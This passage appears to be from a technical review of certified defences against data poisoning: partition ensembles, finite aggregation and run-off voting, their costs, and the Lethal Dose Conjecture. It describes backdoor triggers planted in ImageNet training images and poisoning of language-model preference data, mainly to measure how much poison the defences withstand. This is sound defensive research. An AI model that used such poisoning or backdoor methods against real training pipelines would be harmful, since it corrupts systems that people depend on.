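Most of the published measurements come from the two papers that introduced the methods, by Wang and colleagues in 2022 and Rezaei and colleagues in 2023. Both use the test bed of the original DPA experiments: MNIST with k = 1,200, CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and 250, and GTSRB with k = 50 and 100. Every base model is a Network-in-Network, a small convolutional image classifier from 2013, trained with one fixed set of hyperparameters. These models are old and weak, so the differences between methods matter more than the absolute figures.

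The two papers report identical DPA figures at every attack size they share, and their figures for finite aggregation (FA) differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so one table can hold both sets of results. The table gives certified fractions with d = 16, the only spreading degree for which Rezaei and colleagues cover all five settings.

| Setting | Attack size | DPA | FA | DPA + run-off | FA + run-off |
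|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 1,200 | 100 | 92.11% | 92.75% | 92.38% | 92.80% |
| | 300 | 77.12% | 78.91% | 79.43% | 80.26% |
| | 500 | 32.42% | 31.97% | 37.15% | 36.76% |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 5 | 58.07% | 60.55% | 59.80% | 61.71% |
| | 10 | 46.44% | 48.85% | 49.09% | 51.18% |
| | 20 | 19.36% | 19.90% | 21.30% | 22.08% |
| CIFAR-10, k = 250 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 37.90% | 40.71% |
| | 40 | 18.99% | 21.99% | 23.16% | 26.38% |
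| | 60 | 9.25% | 11.09% | 12.39% | 14.64% |
| GTSRB, k = 50 | 5 | 82.32% | 82.71% | 82.64% | 82.59% |
| | 15 | 64.14% | 63.77% | 65.96% | 65.47% |
| | 22 | 37.73% | 35.54% | 39.18% | 38.89% |
| GTSRB, k = 100 | 5 | 46.16% | 48.19% | 46.09% | 48.00% |
| | 15 | 30.19% | 33.95% | 33.45% | 35.76% |
| | 30 | 12.75% | 13.82% | 15.93% | 16.32% |

The combination beats DPA in all 15 rows, by 0.3 to 7.4 points, and is the best of the four methods in 10 of them.

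### Gains from overlapping training sets

Wang and colleagues report the largest gains for finite aggregation over DPA at a spreading degree of d = 32: 3.05 points on MNIST (attack size 300), 3.87 on CIFAR-10 (k = 50, attack size 10) and 4.77 on GTSRB (k = 100, attack size 15). Smaller spreading degrees add less, as their CIFAR-10 results with k = 250 show.

| Spreading degree d | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified at attack size 20 | Images whose radius grows | Average growth among them |
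|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPA) | 35.21% | 55.84% | 34.01% | – | – |
| 3 | 35.15% | 56.11% | 34.08% | 0.3% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 35.24% | 56.06% | 34.92% | 15.3% | 1.30 |
| 8 | 35.18% | 55.88% | 36.05% | 36.1% | 1.75 |
| 16 | 35.24% | 55.90% | 37.56% | 50.4% | 3.21 |

Neither accuracy changes much with d. Across all five settings, the accuracy of the vote stays within 0.5 points of DPA's.

In the last two columns, Wang and colleagues compare two certificates on the same models, certifying each image once with Theorem 2 and once with DPA's rule. The measured gain can't be negative, and it reflects only the better certificate because randomness in training affects both results equally.

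With d = 16, the vote classifies 55.9% of the images correctly, and 50.4% of all images get a larger radius. Wang and colleagues set the radius of misclassified images to −1 under both certificates, so only correctly classified images can gain. About nine in ten of them do, by 3.2 changes on average.

With d = 32 on MNIST, the certified radius grows for 58.0% of the images, by 17.9 changes on average. A typical MNIST radius is about 440, so this is an improvement of about 4%. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, half of the images that DPA classifies correctly have a radius below about 27, and for these images 3.2 extra changes are an increase of more than 10%. The gains are smallest in absolute terms with k = 50, where the radius cannot exceed 25. With d = 32, 37.9% of CIFAR-10 images gain 1.18 changes on average and 29.7% of GTSRB images gain 1.20.

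### Why the gain from overlap fades

The benefit of overlap shrinks as attacks grow. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy is higher with finite aggregation than with DPA by 3.87 percentage points at attack size 10, 2.57 at size 15 and 0.57 at size 20. On MNIST at attack size 500, finite aggregation with d = 32 has a lower certified accuracy than DPA, 31.09% compared with 32.42%.

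Large certificates require a nearly unanimous vote, and overlap helps only where models that share a shard disagree. To survive 500 changes under DPA with 1,200 models, the winner must lead by at least 1,000 votes. If the winner had 92% of the vote and models voted independently, about 7% of the 38,400 shards at d = 32, or more than 2,600, would train only models that chose the winner. An attacker could corrupt 500 of these, and each would do as much damage as a corrupted shard under DPA, so Theorem 2 would give no advantage.

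This explains a gain of zero but not a loss, since Theorem 2 is never weaker than DPA's certificate at the same lead. The loss must come from the votes. FA trains different models, and on MNIST with d = 32 their average accuracy was 76.54%, compared with 76.92% for DPA's. A fall of 0.38 points can reduce the winner's lead by up to 0.76% of the vote, which with k = 1,200 lowers the number of changes it can withstand by four or five. Between attack sizes 400 and 500, each extra change lowers the certified fraction by about 0.3 points. The expected loss is therefore up to about 1.3 points, close to the 1.33 observed. This estimate is rough because the average covers all the digits, and the near-unanimous ones may behave differently.

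The traffic-sign results fit the same explanation. With k = 50 and d = 16, FA's models were 1.4 percentage points less accurate than DPA's, and the share of images FA certified at attack size 22 was 2.19 points lower. With d = 32, FA's models were only about half a point less accurate, and the share it certified was 0.58 points higher.

The exception is attack size 24 on the same dataset, where having fewer ties helps FA most. At that size, FA with d = 32 certifies 3.34 points more than DPA.

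### Gains from the second round

Run-off election (ROE) improves certified accuracy over DPA mostly at larger attack sizes. On MNIST, the gain rises steadily from 0.27 points at attack size 100 to 4.73 at size 500. The paper's table shows maximum gains of 4.17 points on CIFAR-10 (k = 250, attack size 40) and 4.02 on GTSRB (k = 100, attack size 20). The text gives lower maxima for these two datasets, 3.14 and 3.18 points, which are the gains at the largest attack size in each setting.

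Rezaei and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of models in use. Because the second round uses every model, a fixed number of poisoned models makes up a smaller share of those that affect the result. The gain also depends on how many images are close to losing their certificate. At small attack sizes, most correct predictions already have a larger lead than they need, so widening it doesn't certify more images. The second round also sometimes overturns a correct first-round result. On GTSRB with k = 100, the gains from wider leads and the losses from overturned results roughly cancel at attack size 5, where ROE certifies 0.07 percentage points fewer images than DPA. Adding ROE to finite aggregation lowers certified accuracy by up to 0.25 points at the same attack size.

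The gain also shrinks near the ceiling, since a second round cannot improve a unanimous vote. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, it falls from 2.65 points at attack size 18 to 1.94 at size 20. ROE still beats DPA at every large attack size in the table, while overlap sometimes falls behind. The relative gain can be substantial even when few images are still certified. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and attack size 60, ROE certifies about a third more images than DPA (12.39% against 9.25%).

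Which of the two refinements certifies more depends on the attack size. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, finite aggregation with d = 32 certifies 1.51 points more than DPA with a run-off at attack size 5. The two are level at size 15, and the run-off is 1.37 points ahead at size 20, even though finite aggregation trains 32 times as many models.

### The two gains nearly add up

Overlap and run-off voting both draw on the same third-class votes, but combining them keeps most of their separate gains. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and attack size 20, overlap alone adds 3.55 points to DPA's certified accuracy of 34.01%, and the run-off alone adds 3.89. Together they add 6.70 points, or 90% of the sum.

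In all the CIFAR-10 settings Rezaei and colleagues tested, the combined gain was between 77% and 112% of the sum of the separate gains. On MNIST it was lower, between 67% and 82% for attack sizes up to 400. The largest combined gain in any setting was 7.39 points, on CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and attack size 40.

The earlier calculation with k = 250 suggested that overlap should add less once a run-off is in place. It does at attack size 20, where overlap adds 3.55 points under plurality voting and 2.81 under the run-off, but at sizes 40, 50 and 60 it adds slightly more under the run-off. The calculation used one input with fixed vote shares, whereas the gain in certified fraction depends on the images near the threshold, which differ between the two rules. An image barely certified against 50 changes with a run-off usually has a smaller first-round lead than one barely certified without it.

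Overlap can also lower certified accuracy when a run-off is already in use, as it does on GTSRB with k = 50 and d = 16 at all three attack sizes in the table above. Those are the models whose accuracy had dropped, so the likely cause is again the votes rather than the certificate.

### How much the results vary between training runs

Several of these differences are below one point, and most come from a single training run per setting. Rezaei and colleagues repeated one setting, CIFAR-10 with k = 50, using different random seeds. They ran the two disjoint methods 16 times each and the two overlapping methods (d = 16) four times each. The table shows the average certified fractions.

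| Attack size | DPA | FA | DPA + run-off | FA + run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.63% | 60.21% | 60.00% | 61.48% |
| 10 | 46.45% | 48.49% | 49.14% | 50.90% |
| 15 | 33.43% | 34.27% | 36.34% | 37.16% |
| 18 | 25.26% | 25.44% | 27.65% | 28.45% |
| 20 | 19.54% | 19.92% | 21.49% | 22.07% |

(The paper labels the last row as attack size 22, but the values match its other results for size 20.)

The standard deviation between runs is at most 0.26 points. The run-off gains 1.4 to 2.9 points, many times more than that, and its average gain over the five attack sizes is almost the same as in the single run.

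Finite aggregation's gain over DPA shrinks when results are averaged over runs. At attack size 5 it falls from 2.48 points to 1.58, mainly because the single DPA run was nearly three standard deviations below the mean. At size 18 it falls from 0.59 points to 0.18. The averages confirm that overlap helps against small attacks, but with d = 16 and k = 50 it adds less than half a point against attacks of 18 or more.

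Near-additivity survives the check. At attack size 10, the separate gains are 2.04 and 2.69 points and the combined gain is 4.45.

The repeated runs cover only one dataset, one value of k and one value of d. If results vary about as much in other settings, the run-off's slight losses at small attack sizes and most of the gains from overlap at d = 3 are indistinguishable from zero.

### From certified fractions to radius

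A gain in percentage points doesn't measure how many more poisoned examples a prediction can withstand. On MNIST near attack size 500, many images have similar radii, so a small increase in radius brings many of them over the threshold. The run-off's gain of 4.73 points there corresponds to a radius increase of roughly 16 changes, or 3%.

Neither paper reports median radii for these four methods, but linear interpolation between the published attack sizes gives an estimate. The next table shows the attack size up to which a given share of test images remains certified, with d = 16 for the overlapping ensembles. In two settings, fewer than half of the images are certified even at the smallest attack size that Rezaei and colleagues list, so the table uses 30% instead of the median.

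| Setting | Share of test images | DPA | FA | DPA + run-off | FA + run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 1,200 | 50% | 440 | 441 | 455 | 454 |
| GTSRB, k = 50 | 50% | 19.7 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 50% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| GTSRB, k = 100 | 30% | 15 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 250 | 30% | 25 | 30 | 31 | 35 |

On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the median test image has a radius, always a whole number, of 8 under DPA, 9 with either refinement alone, and 10 with both. The averages over repeated seeds give the same whole numbers. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, so using both refinements raises the guarantee from four altered images to five.

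The relative gain is much larger where the individual models are weak. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and GTSRB with k = 100, a single model is right only about 35% of the time, and the two refinements together raise the estimated attack size by 38% and 27%, respectively. On MNIST and on GTSRB with k = 50, where a single model is right about three quarters of the time, they raise it by 2% or 3%. CIFAR-10 with k = 50 lies in between in both single-model accuracy and relative gain. This pattern is expected from the certificates, because accurate models seldom disagree. The comparison is approximate because two of the rows use a different share of the images.

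### Reruns on newer models

A search for 2025 and 2026 reruns of these comparisons found one for run-off election and none for finite aggregation. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker tested run-off election on three small open language models (OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B). They split a dataset of human preferences, pairs of a better and a worse answer, into 20 shards and fine-tuned one copy of each model per shard. The 20 copies then voted on every token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token provably stays the same.

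| Model | 1 change, plurality | 1 change, run-off | 5 changes, plurality | 5 changes, run-off | 9 changes, plurality | 9 changes, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 100% | 70.2% | 96.3% | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 100% | 45.2% | 90.6% | 9.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 100% | 67.4% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% |

These gains, up to 45 points, are much larger than those on images. A reply can begin in many reasonable ways, so the models' first choices are probably spread over several tokens even when the models agree on which of two tokens is better. With 20 models, plurality voting can certify nine changes only if the vote is unanimous or nearly unanimous. The run-off can certify nine changes with about 15 first choices for the winning token, provided that at least 19 models prefer it to every rival.

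The run-off figures may nevertheless overstate the number of changes tolerated by one. Rezaei and colleagues' certificate covers only attacks with fewer changes than its value, which is always at least 1. Counting a prompt as stable against one change whenever its certificate is at least 1 would therefore give 100% for any model, and the table shows 100% for all three. Those figures could also be correct, if the second round protected every close vote, including the 14% of prompts for which Gemma2-2B's plurality vote could not survive one change. If the figures are off by one, the last column is for eight changes. Interpolating the plurality results to eight changes leaves gains of about 10, 24 and 17 points for the three models, instead of 16, 33 and 31. The run-off would still help much more than it does on images.

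The guarantee also extends slightly beyond the first token. Against five changes to the preference data, an average of 1.3 to 2.1 opening tokens provably stay the same under plurality voting, compared with 3.2 to 4.5 under run-off voting. Against nine changes, the average is at most 1.3 under either rule.

These percentages count tokens that stay the same, whether or not the tokens are good, so they are not certified fractions. A run-off that made the first token worse but more stable would score well. The percentages also cover only poisoning of the preference data, not of the much larger pretraining dataset.

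Other recent work on certified defences uses plain DPA as its partition-ensemble baseline. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DPA with 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) reproduces DPA's MNIST curves from the 2020 paper and finds that DPA still gives stronger guarantees against label flips than its own method. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, include DPA among their baselines for classifiers that learn from a handful of labelled images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compare their certificates with the plain plurality certificate.

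Testing the refinements on graphs would be informative, because splitting the data leaves the models especially weak there. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports that on Cora-ML, a network of linked scientific papers, an ensemble of 80 models classifies only about 40% of the papers correctly, while a single model trained on all the labels reaches 79%. Having each model generate extra labels for its own shard raises the ensemble's accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The method uses disjoint shards and plurality voting, so the results don't show how much a run-off round would add, with or without the extra labels.

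## Training cost and comparisons at equal compute

Finite aggregation (FA) requires training up to 32 times as many models as DPA to achieve its gains, while run-off election reuses DPA's models. Comparing the methods at the same k gives every model the same amount of data but does not account for this difference in total training compute.

### What each method costs

The table uses n for the number of training examples. An epoch is one pass by every model over its own training set.

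| Method | Models trained | Examples processed per epoch | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 1 | n | 1 |
| DPA, with or without run-off | k | n | k |
| FA, with or without run-off | kd | dn | kd |

DPA splits the training data among its k models, so together they process each example once per epoch. Training all k therefore takes roughly as much computation as training one model of the same architecture on all the data for the same number of epochs. In FA, each example belongs to d training sets, which multiplies the total by d. The run-off requires no extra training or forward passes, because a single forward pass gives a model's votes in both rounds.

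Wang and colleagues' largest ensemble, for MNIST with k = 1,200 and d = 32, has 38,400 networks, each trained on about 50 images. Their largest CIFAR-10 ensemble (k = 250, d = 16) has 4,000 networks, and their largest GTSRB ensemble (k = 100, d = 32) has 3,200.

Rezaei and colleagues report training times for CIFAR-10 with k = 250 on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. DPA with a run-off took about 3 hours, and FA with d = 16 took 47.3 hours. Both come to about 43 seconds per model, so total training time grows in proportion to d, as expected from the table. Training the models in parallel on many graphics cards shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

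Training happens once, but the ensemble has to run again for every input. Classifying one digit with the largest MNIST ensemble takes 38,400 forward passes, compared with 1,200 for DPA. A laboratory with a fixed test set can load each model once, record its votes and delete it, but a live service has to keep all the models available.

### Work per certificate

Computing certificates takes little compute compared with training. For DPA, a program only compares the winner's vote count with each rival's. For FA, it also needs the power of all kd shards against each rival, so each MNIST digit requires nine lists of up to 38,400 numbers.

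Run-off election also checks pairs of rivals that might keep the winner out of the final, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. With disjoint shards, however, a program only needs to check the two rivals closest behind the winner. Widening the gap between the winner and a rival never reduces the number of poisoned samples needed to eliminate the winner, so no other pair requires fewer.

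This shortcut matters for language models. Ghitu and Wicker put a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, which would mean comparing 1.25 billion pairs for each token of a reply. With the shortcut, most of the work is comparing the winner with each of the other tokens, which takes about a million comparisons for 20 models.

The shortcut fails for overlapping shards because the amount of poisoning needed to eliminate the winner depends on which voters share a shard as well as on the gaps. The program therefore has to examine every pair of rivals. With 861 pairs of traffic signs, k = 100 and d = 32, it calculates about 2.8 million shard weights per image. This is little work for an ordinary processor because each weight is a short sum. If n(x) of the d models trained on a shard voted for class x, the shard's weight against winner c and rivals a and b is d + 2n(c) − n(a) − n(b).

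Other certificates require much more computation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues combine label-flip certificates for the individual models by solving a knapsack problem for each rival class, and the computation grows with the square of the number of partitions. Ooi leaves the ensemble unchanged and uses an integer program to search for the worst single attack on a whole batch of test inputs. The program can handle both overlapping shards and run-off voting. It certified up to 14% more test inputs than the per-input DPA certificate, but its guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole.

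### Run-off against overlap

Rezaei and colleagues say their approach often beats the previous state of the art with 32 times less computing power. To check this, the next table shows the certified fraction for DPA with a run-off minus that for FA at the largest d Wang and colleagues tried in each setting. A positive number means DPA with a run-off certifies more images, despite using less computing power. Attack sizes are in brackets.

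| Setting | FA's models per DPA model | Smaller attack | Medium attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 1,200 | 32 | −0.59 (100) | −0.74 (300) | +6.06 (500) |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 32 | −1.51 (5) | −1.22 (10) | +1.37 (20) |
| CIFAR-10, k = 250 | 16 | +0.34 (20) | +1.17 (40) | +1.30 (60) |
| GTSRB, k = 50 | 32 | −0.88 (5) | −0.36 (15) | +0.87 (22) |
| GTSRB, k = 100 | 32 | −2.30 (5) | −1.51 (15) | −0.19 (20) |

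The claim holds for large attacks but not for small ones. Overlap helps least when the vote has to be nearly unanimous, and the run-off helps least when most correct predictions already have a large lead. In the last row, the two methods perform about equally at attack size 20, and the run-off is 2.11 points ahead of FA with d = 16 at size 30. Differences of less than about half a point could easily come from randomness in training.

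Where FA wins in this table, the margin is at most 2.3 points, and FA requires 32 times as much training and 32 times as many forward passes per prediction.

### Points gained per unit of training

The compute needed to train one complete DPA ensemble is a convenient unit, since FA needs d times as much. The middle columns of the next table show how many percentage points each additional unit adds to the certified fraction as d grows. The last column shows the total gain from adding a run-off to DPA, which requires no extra training.

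| Setting | Attack size | From d = 1 to 8 | From d = 8 to 16 | From d = 16 to 32 | Run-off, total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 1,200 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.31 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 2.65 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 250 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.19 | – | 3.89 |
| GTSRB, k = 50 | 15 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1.82 |
| GTSRB, k = 100 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.26 |

Each additional unit of training adds at most about a third of a point. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, FA adds 3.55 points at attack size 20 but needs 44 more GPU hours, or about 12 hours per point. If the developer already uses run-off voting, FA adds only 2.81 points for the same 44 hours.

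A small amount of overlap can bring almost no benefit. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, raising d from 1 to 5 requires training 200 more models but adds only 0.18 points at attack size 10. In four of the five settings, the return per unit either is lower between d = 16 and d = 32 than between d = 8 and d = 16, or has not been measured. The exception is GTSRB with k = 50, where the accuracy of FA's models happened to dip at d = 16.

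Developers can also use additional models to raise k. FA with k = 50 and d = 5 and DPA with k = 250 both use 250 models, so each needs 250 forward passes per prediction. FA takes five times as much training because each of its models sees 1,000 images instead of 200. FA certifies slightly more images than DPA at attack size 10 (46.62% vs. 44.31%) but far fewer at size 20 (19.63% vs. 34.01%). The larger k, however, lowers accuracy on clean data from 70.32% to 55.84%. Raising k is a much better use of 250 models for a developer who can accept that loss and worries mainly about large attacks.

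### DPA*: the same number of models without overlap

A fair test of overlap compares FA with a method that trains the same number of models on the same amount of data. Rezaei and colleagues use DPA* for this comparison. DPA* is their variant of DPA that trains d models on each disjoint shard with different random seeds and averages their logits to cast one vote. DPA* and FA both train kd models, each on about 1/k of the data, and need kd forward passes per prediction.

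The two methods use the additional models differently. FA has kd voters, each no more accurate than a DPA voter, and reduces the share of the vote gap that one corrupted shard can remove. DPA* still has k voters, so a corrupted shard can do as much damage as in DPA. But averaging makes each vote less dependent on the random seed, which can increase the winner's lead. DPA* uses DPA's certificate, applied to the k group votes.

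How much averaging helps depends on why the models disagree, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each model votes for dog with probability 60% and for cat with probability 40%, and dog wins ties. With k = 50, DPA expects a vote of 30 to 20 and has a radius of 5. There are two extreme cases for DPA* with d = 16:

- If all the disagreement comes from the seeds, averaging 16 models per shard changes the vote to about 42 to 8 and the radius to 17. (This assumes that the difference between a model's two logits follows a bell curve.)
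- If all of it comes from the training data, the 16 models on a shard vote alike and the radius stays at 5.

With the same 800 models voting independently, FA also has a radius of about 5, and it could not exceed 8 even with unlimited models.

The measurements on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 lie between these extremes. At attack size 20, DPA certifies 19.36% of the test images. With d = 16, overlap raises this by 0.54 points to 19.90%, and averaging (DPA*) raises it by 6.61 points to 25.97%. Even with plain plurality voting, DPA* beats FA with a run-off, which certifies 22.08%. Attack size 20 is unfavourable to FA, whose gain in this setting is largest near size 10, but the result still weakens the case for overlap. FA's advantage over DPA shows that more models help, but here the same number of models gives about twelve times the gain when models sharing a shard average their scores.

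### The gain of up to 27 points

Rezaei and colleagues report in their abstract that applying a run-off to DPA*, a boosted version of DPA, gains around 12 to 27 points over the previous state of the art. The gain of about 27 points comes from a single setting, CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, at attack size 20.

| Method, all with k = 50 and d = 32 | Certified fraction | Step |
|---|---|---|
| FA | 19.93% | – |
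| DPA* | 46.95% | +27.02 |
| DPA* + run-off | 47.61% | +0.66 |

Almost all of the 27-point gain is the difference between DPA* and FA. Run-off voting contributes 0.66 points, less than the 1.94 points it adds to plain DPA at the same attack size.

The DPA* figure is also hard to interpret. Doubling d from 16 to 32 raises it by 21 points, from 25.97% to 46.95%, but changes DPA* by less than one point in both GTSRB settings. A small effect is also what basic statistics would suggest. If the seeds' effects on the logits are independent, averaging 16 models removes 94% of the variance they cause, and averaging 32 removes 97%. Yet going from 16 to 32 models per shard added about three times as many points as going from 1 to 16, which added 6.61.

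A certified fraction of 46.95% would also require remarkable agreement among the voters. With 50 voters, the winner needs a lead of at least 40 votes to withstand 20 changes, which takes at least 41 votes. The correct class would have to receive that many on nearly half of all test images, but the DPA ensemble classifies only about 70% of them correctly by any margin.

Rezaei and colleagues do not explain the jump at d = 32. They repeated their runs with different seeds for DPA and FA, with and without a run-off, but not for DPA*. Ghitu and Wicker's later test of run-off voting trains one model per shard, so it does not test DPA* either. Until someone reproduces the d = 32 result, the 6-point advantage over FA at d = 16 is a safer estimate of the gain from averaging in this setting.

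### Partition ensembles on ImageNet

The standard benchmarks have small images and at most about 60,000 training examples. Wang and Feizi measured how much compute it takes to train DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They questioned the practice of using the same base-model architecture regardless of k, since a model trained on a sixteenth of the data may not need to be as large as one trained on all of it.

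They therefore divide the width of each layer by the square root of k. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so each model needs about 1/k of the computation to run. In theory, the whole ensemble then classifies an image with the same computation as one full-width model. It should also train in 1/k of the time, because each of the k models needs 1/k of the computation per image and trains on 1/k of the images.

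The table shows measurements from a single RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card. The first row is for one model trained on all the data. The last column counts an image as correct if its class is among 100 guesses.

| k | Layer width | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy, one guess | Accuracy, 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 h | 13.6 s | 52.53% | 97.03% |
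| 3 | 74 | 3.7 h | 26.6 s | 35.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 h | 29.9 s | 32.06% | 91.95% |
| 7 | 48 | 3.0 h | 44.7 s | 25.96% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 h | 56.0 s | 23.57% | 86.85% |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 h | 77.9 s | 18.29% | 83.17% |

Every ensemble trains faster than the single model, but the time saved is much less than predicted in theory. Training 16 models should take about 20 minutes but takes 2.9 hours. Classification takes 5.7 times as long as with one model, or 8 times as long if the graphics card processes 128 images at once instead of 512. Both are still faster than using 16 full-width models, which would take 16 times as long as one. Wang and Feizi explain that computation in the first layer and the final 1,000-class layer grows only in proportion to the width, so these layers account for most of the computation once the rest of the network is narrow. Tasks with fewer classes should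 come closer to the predicted savings.

The serious drawback is lower accuracy, which falls by almost two thirds with 16 models, for certificates that cannot exceed eight changes. The main reason is that each model trains on less data, rather than that the networks are narrower. A single model of width 64 trained on all the data still reaches 50.72%, less than two points below the model of width 128. A model of width 64 trained on a quarter of the data reaches only 24.02%, and voting among four such models recovers only 8 points.

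The ensembles withstood some attacks far larger than their certificates cover. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a black square to some training images and changing their labels. With a 16-by-16-pixel square and 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 70.27% of test images against the single model and 22.51% against 16 models. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded about 97% of the time even against 16 models. A one-pixel trigger was much less effective. With 3,843 poisoned images, its success rate was 80.89% against one model but only 2.13% against 16. Splitting the data leaves each model with few poisoned examples, and Wang and Feizi found that models can memorise a few such examples without learning to respond to the trigger in new images.

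Nobody appears to have tried narrower networks with FA. In theory, dividing the width by the square root of kd would cancel the d-fold increase in compute for both training and prediction. But for the MNIST ensemble of 38,400 models, this would shrink a layer of 196 channels to one, and fixed overhead would dominate the compute long before layers became that narrow. It is also unknown whether such narrow models could still learn the task.

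A developer who fine-tunes an existing language model can't use this remedy either, because the model's size is already fixed. Ghitu and Wicker report that splitting the fine-tuning data adds little computation to training but a great deal to text generation. All 20 copies have to run for every new token, so an ensemble of 4-billion-parameter models needs as much computation as an 80-billion-parameter model. FA with d = 16 would need 320 copies. Ghitu and Wicker also found that fine-tuning only part of each model substantially reduces the delay in generating text but weakens the guarantees.

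## Limits of overlap and voting, and other ways to tighten certificates

Finite aggregation changes which data the voters share, and run-off election changes how the ensemble counts their votes. The certified radius also depends on how much data a voter needs, how many poisoned examples it takes to change a vote, and which output changes the certificate must rule out. Improvements in these factors can increase the radius more than overlap or a second round of voting does.

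### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), by the three researchers who proposed finite aggregation, proposes an upper limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate. The conjecture is that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if one training example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example.

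In the formal version, n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner finds the most likely label for a given input with at least a fixed probability. "Plausible" excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that always answers "cat". An attacker who knows the clean data distribution can then reduce any plausible learner to guessing on that input, with an average attack size on the order of N/n. The limit is higher for inputs that are easier to learn, so a handwritten 1 should withstand more poison than an 8.

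DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit if its base learner is data-efficient enough. With k = N/n shards, each model trains on n examples. If the correct class leads every rival by a fraction m of the votes, DPA's radius is about (m/2)·(N/n). The same argument applies to finite aggregation.

If the conjecture holds, overlap can therefore improve only the constant. Infinite aggregation, the limit of increasing overlap, multiplies DPA's radius by at most 2/(1 + m), or about 1.7 for m = 0.2. A run-off over disjoint shards can't certify a radius above half the number of voters, so it multiplies DPA's radius by at most 1/m, or 5 for m = 0.2.

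### Which cases have a proof

Wang and colleagues prove bounds that fit the conjecture for three idealised problems.

- **Bijection uncovering.** Each of C classes has exactly one kind of input, as if a perfect feature extractor had sorted the images into groups and only the groups' names were missing. A learner needs on the order of C examples. An attacker can pick a class at random and swap its labels with those of the correct class. This changes at most about 2N/C labels and leaves the learner guessing among C names.
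- **Instance memorization.** There are M possible inputs, and their labels have nothing to do with each other. The learner must have seen the input itself, which takes on the order of M examples. The attacker only has to relabel its N/M copies.
- **Isotropic Gaussian classification.** Each of C classes is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. A learner needs at least on the order of C/Δ examples, and poisoning on the order of NΔ/C is enough to defeat any defence. Δ is close to 0 when the input is almost equally far from the two nearest cloud centres.

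They also give a more general argument about two possible data distributions that call for different labels on the same input. If the distributions are hard to tell apart, a learner needs many examples to choose between them, and an attacker can make one look like the other with few changes.

These proofs give a lower bound on n, but the conjecture also requires a learner that succeeds with about that many examples. Such learners exist for the first two problems but not always for the third.

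The conjecture can hold only for inputs with a reasonably clear label, because no constant factor covers every input whose labels are almost evenly split. Suppose that a training set has a million examples of some input, 51% labelled cat and 49% dog. A learner needs about 1,100 examples to identify the more common label three times out of four, so N/n is about 900. But a majority count over all million examples has a lead of 20,000 and withstands almost that many insertions, which is more than 20 times N/n. If only 50.1% are labelled cat, the count withstands more than 200 times N/n. The Gaussian problem has the same difficulty when Δ is small.

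*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises practical objections to the limit. The value of n is usually unknown, and the hidden constants can make a big difference. The limit may also be too pessimistic for an attacker who only inserts examples and wants to raise the overall error rate, because the same poisons must work against many inputs at once. The paper notes that finite aggregation with k = 1,200 certifies no MNIST images against 600 changes, or 1% of the training set, while the best attack they knew of, using 3%, only lowered an undefended network's accuracy from over 99% to around 90%. The zero only reflects the method's upper limit of k/2 changes, and stronger attacks may exist, but there is a wide gap between what the method certifies and what known attacks achieve.

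### More data-efficient voters

If the conjecture is right, base learners that need less data could tighten certificates. Wang and colleagues tried this by changing DPA's data augmentation, the random alterations of training images that make a small dataset go further. With AutoAugment, a published set of policies for these alterations, models matched the original models' accuracy with half as many images on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as many on GTSRB. Raising k accordingly roughly doubled the attack size that DPA tolerated on CIFAR-10 at similar certified accuracy, and more than tripled it on GTSRB. Overlap and a run-off together raised the tolerated attack size by an estimated 38% at most in the settings compared earlier. The new models trained for 600 or 1,000 epochs instead of 200, a much smaller increase in training than the 16-fold increase from overlap with d = 16.

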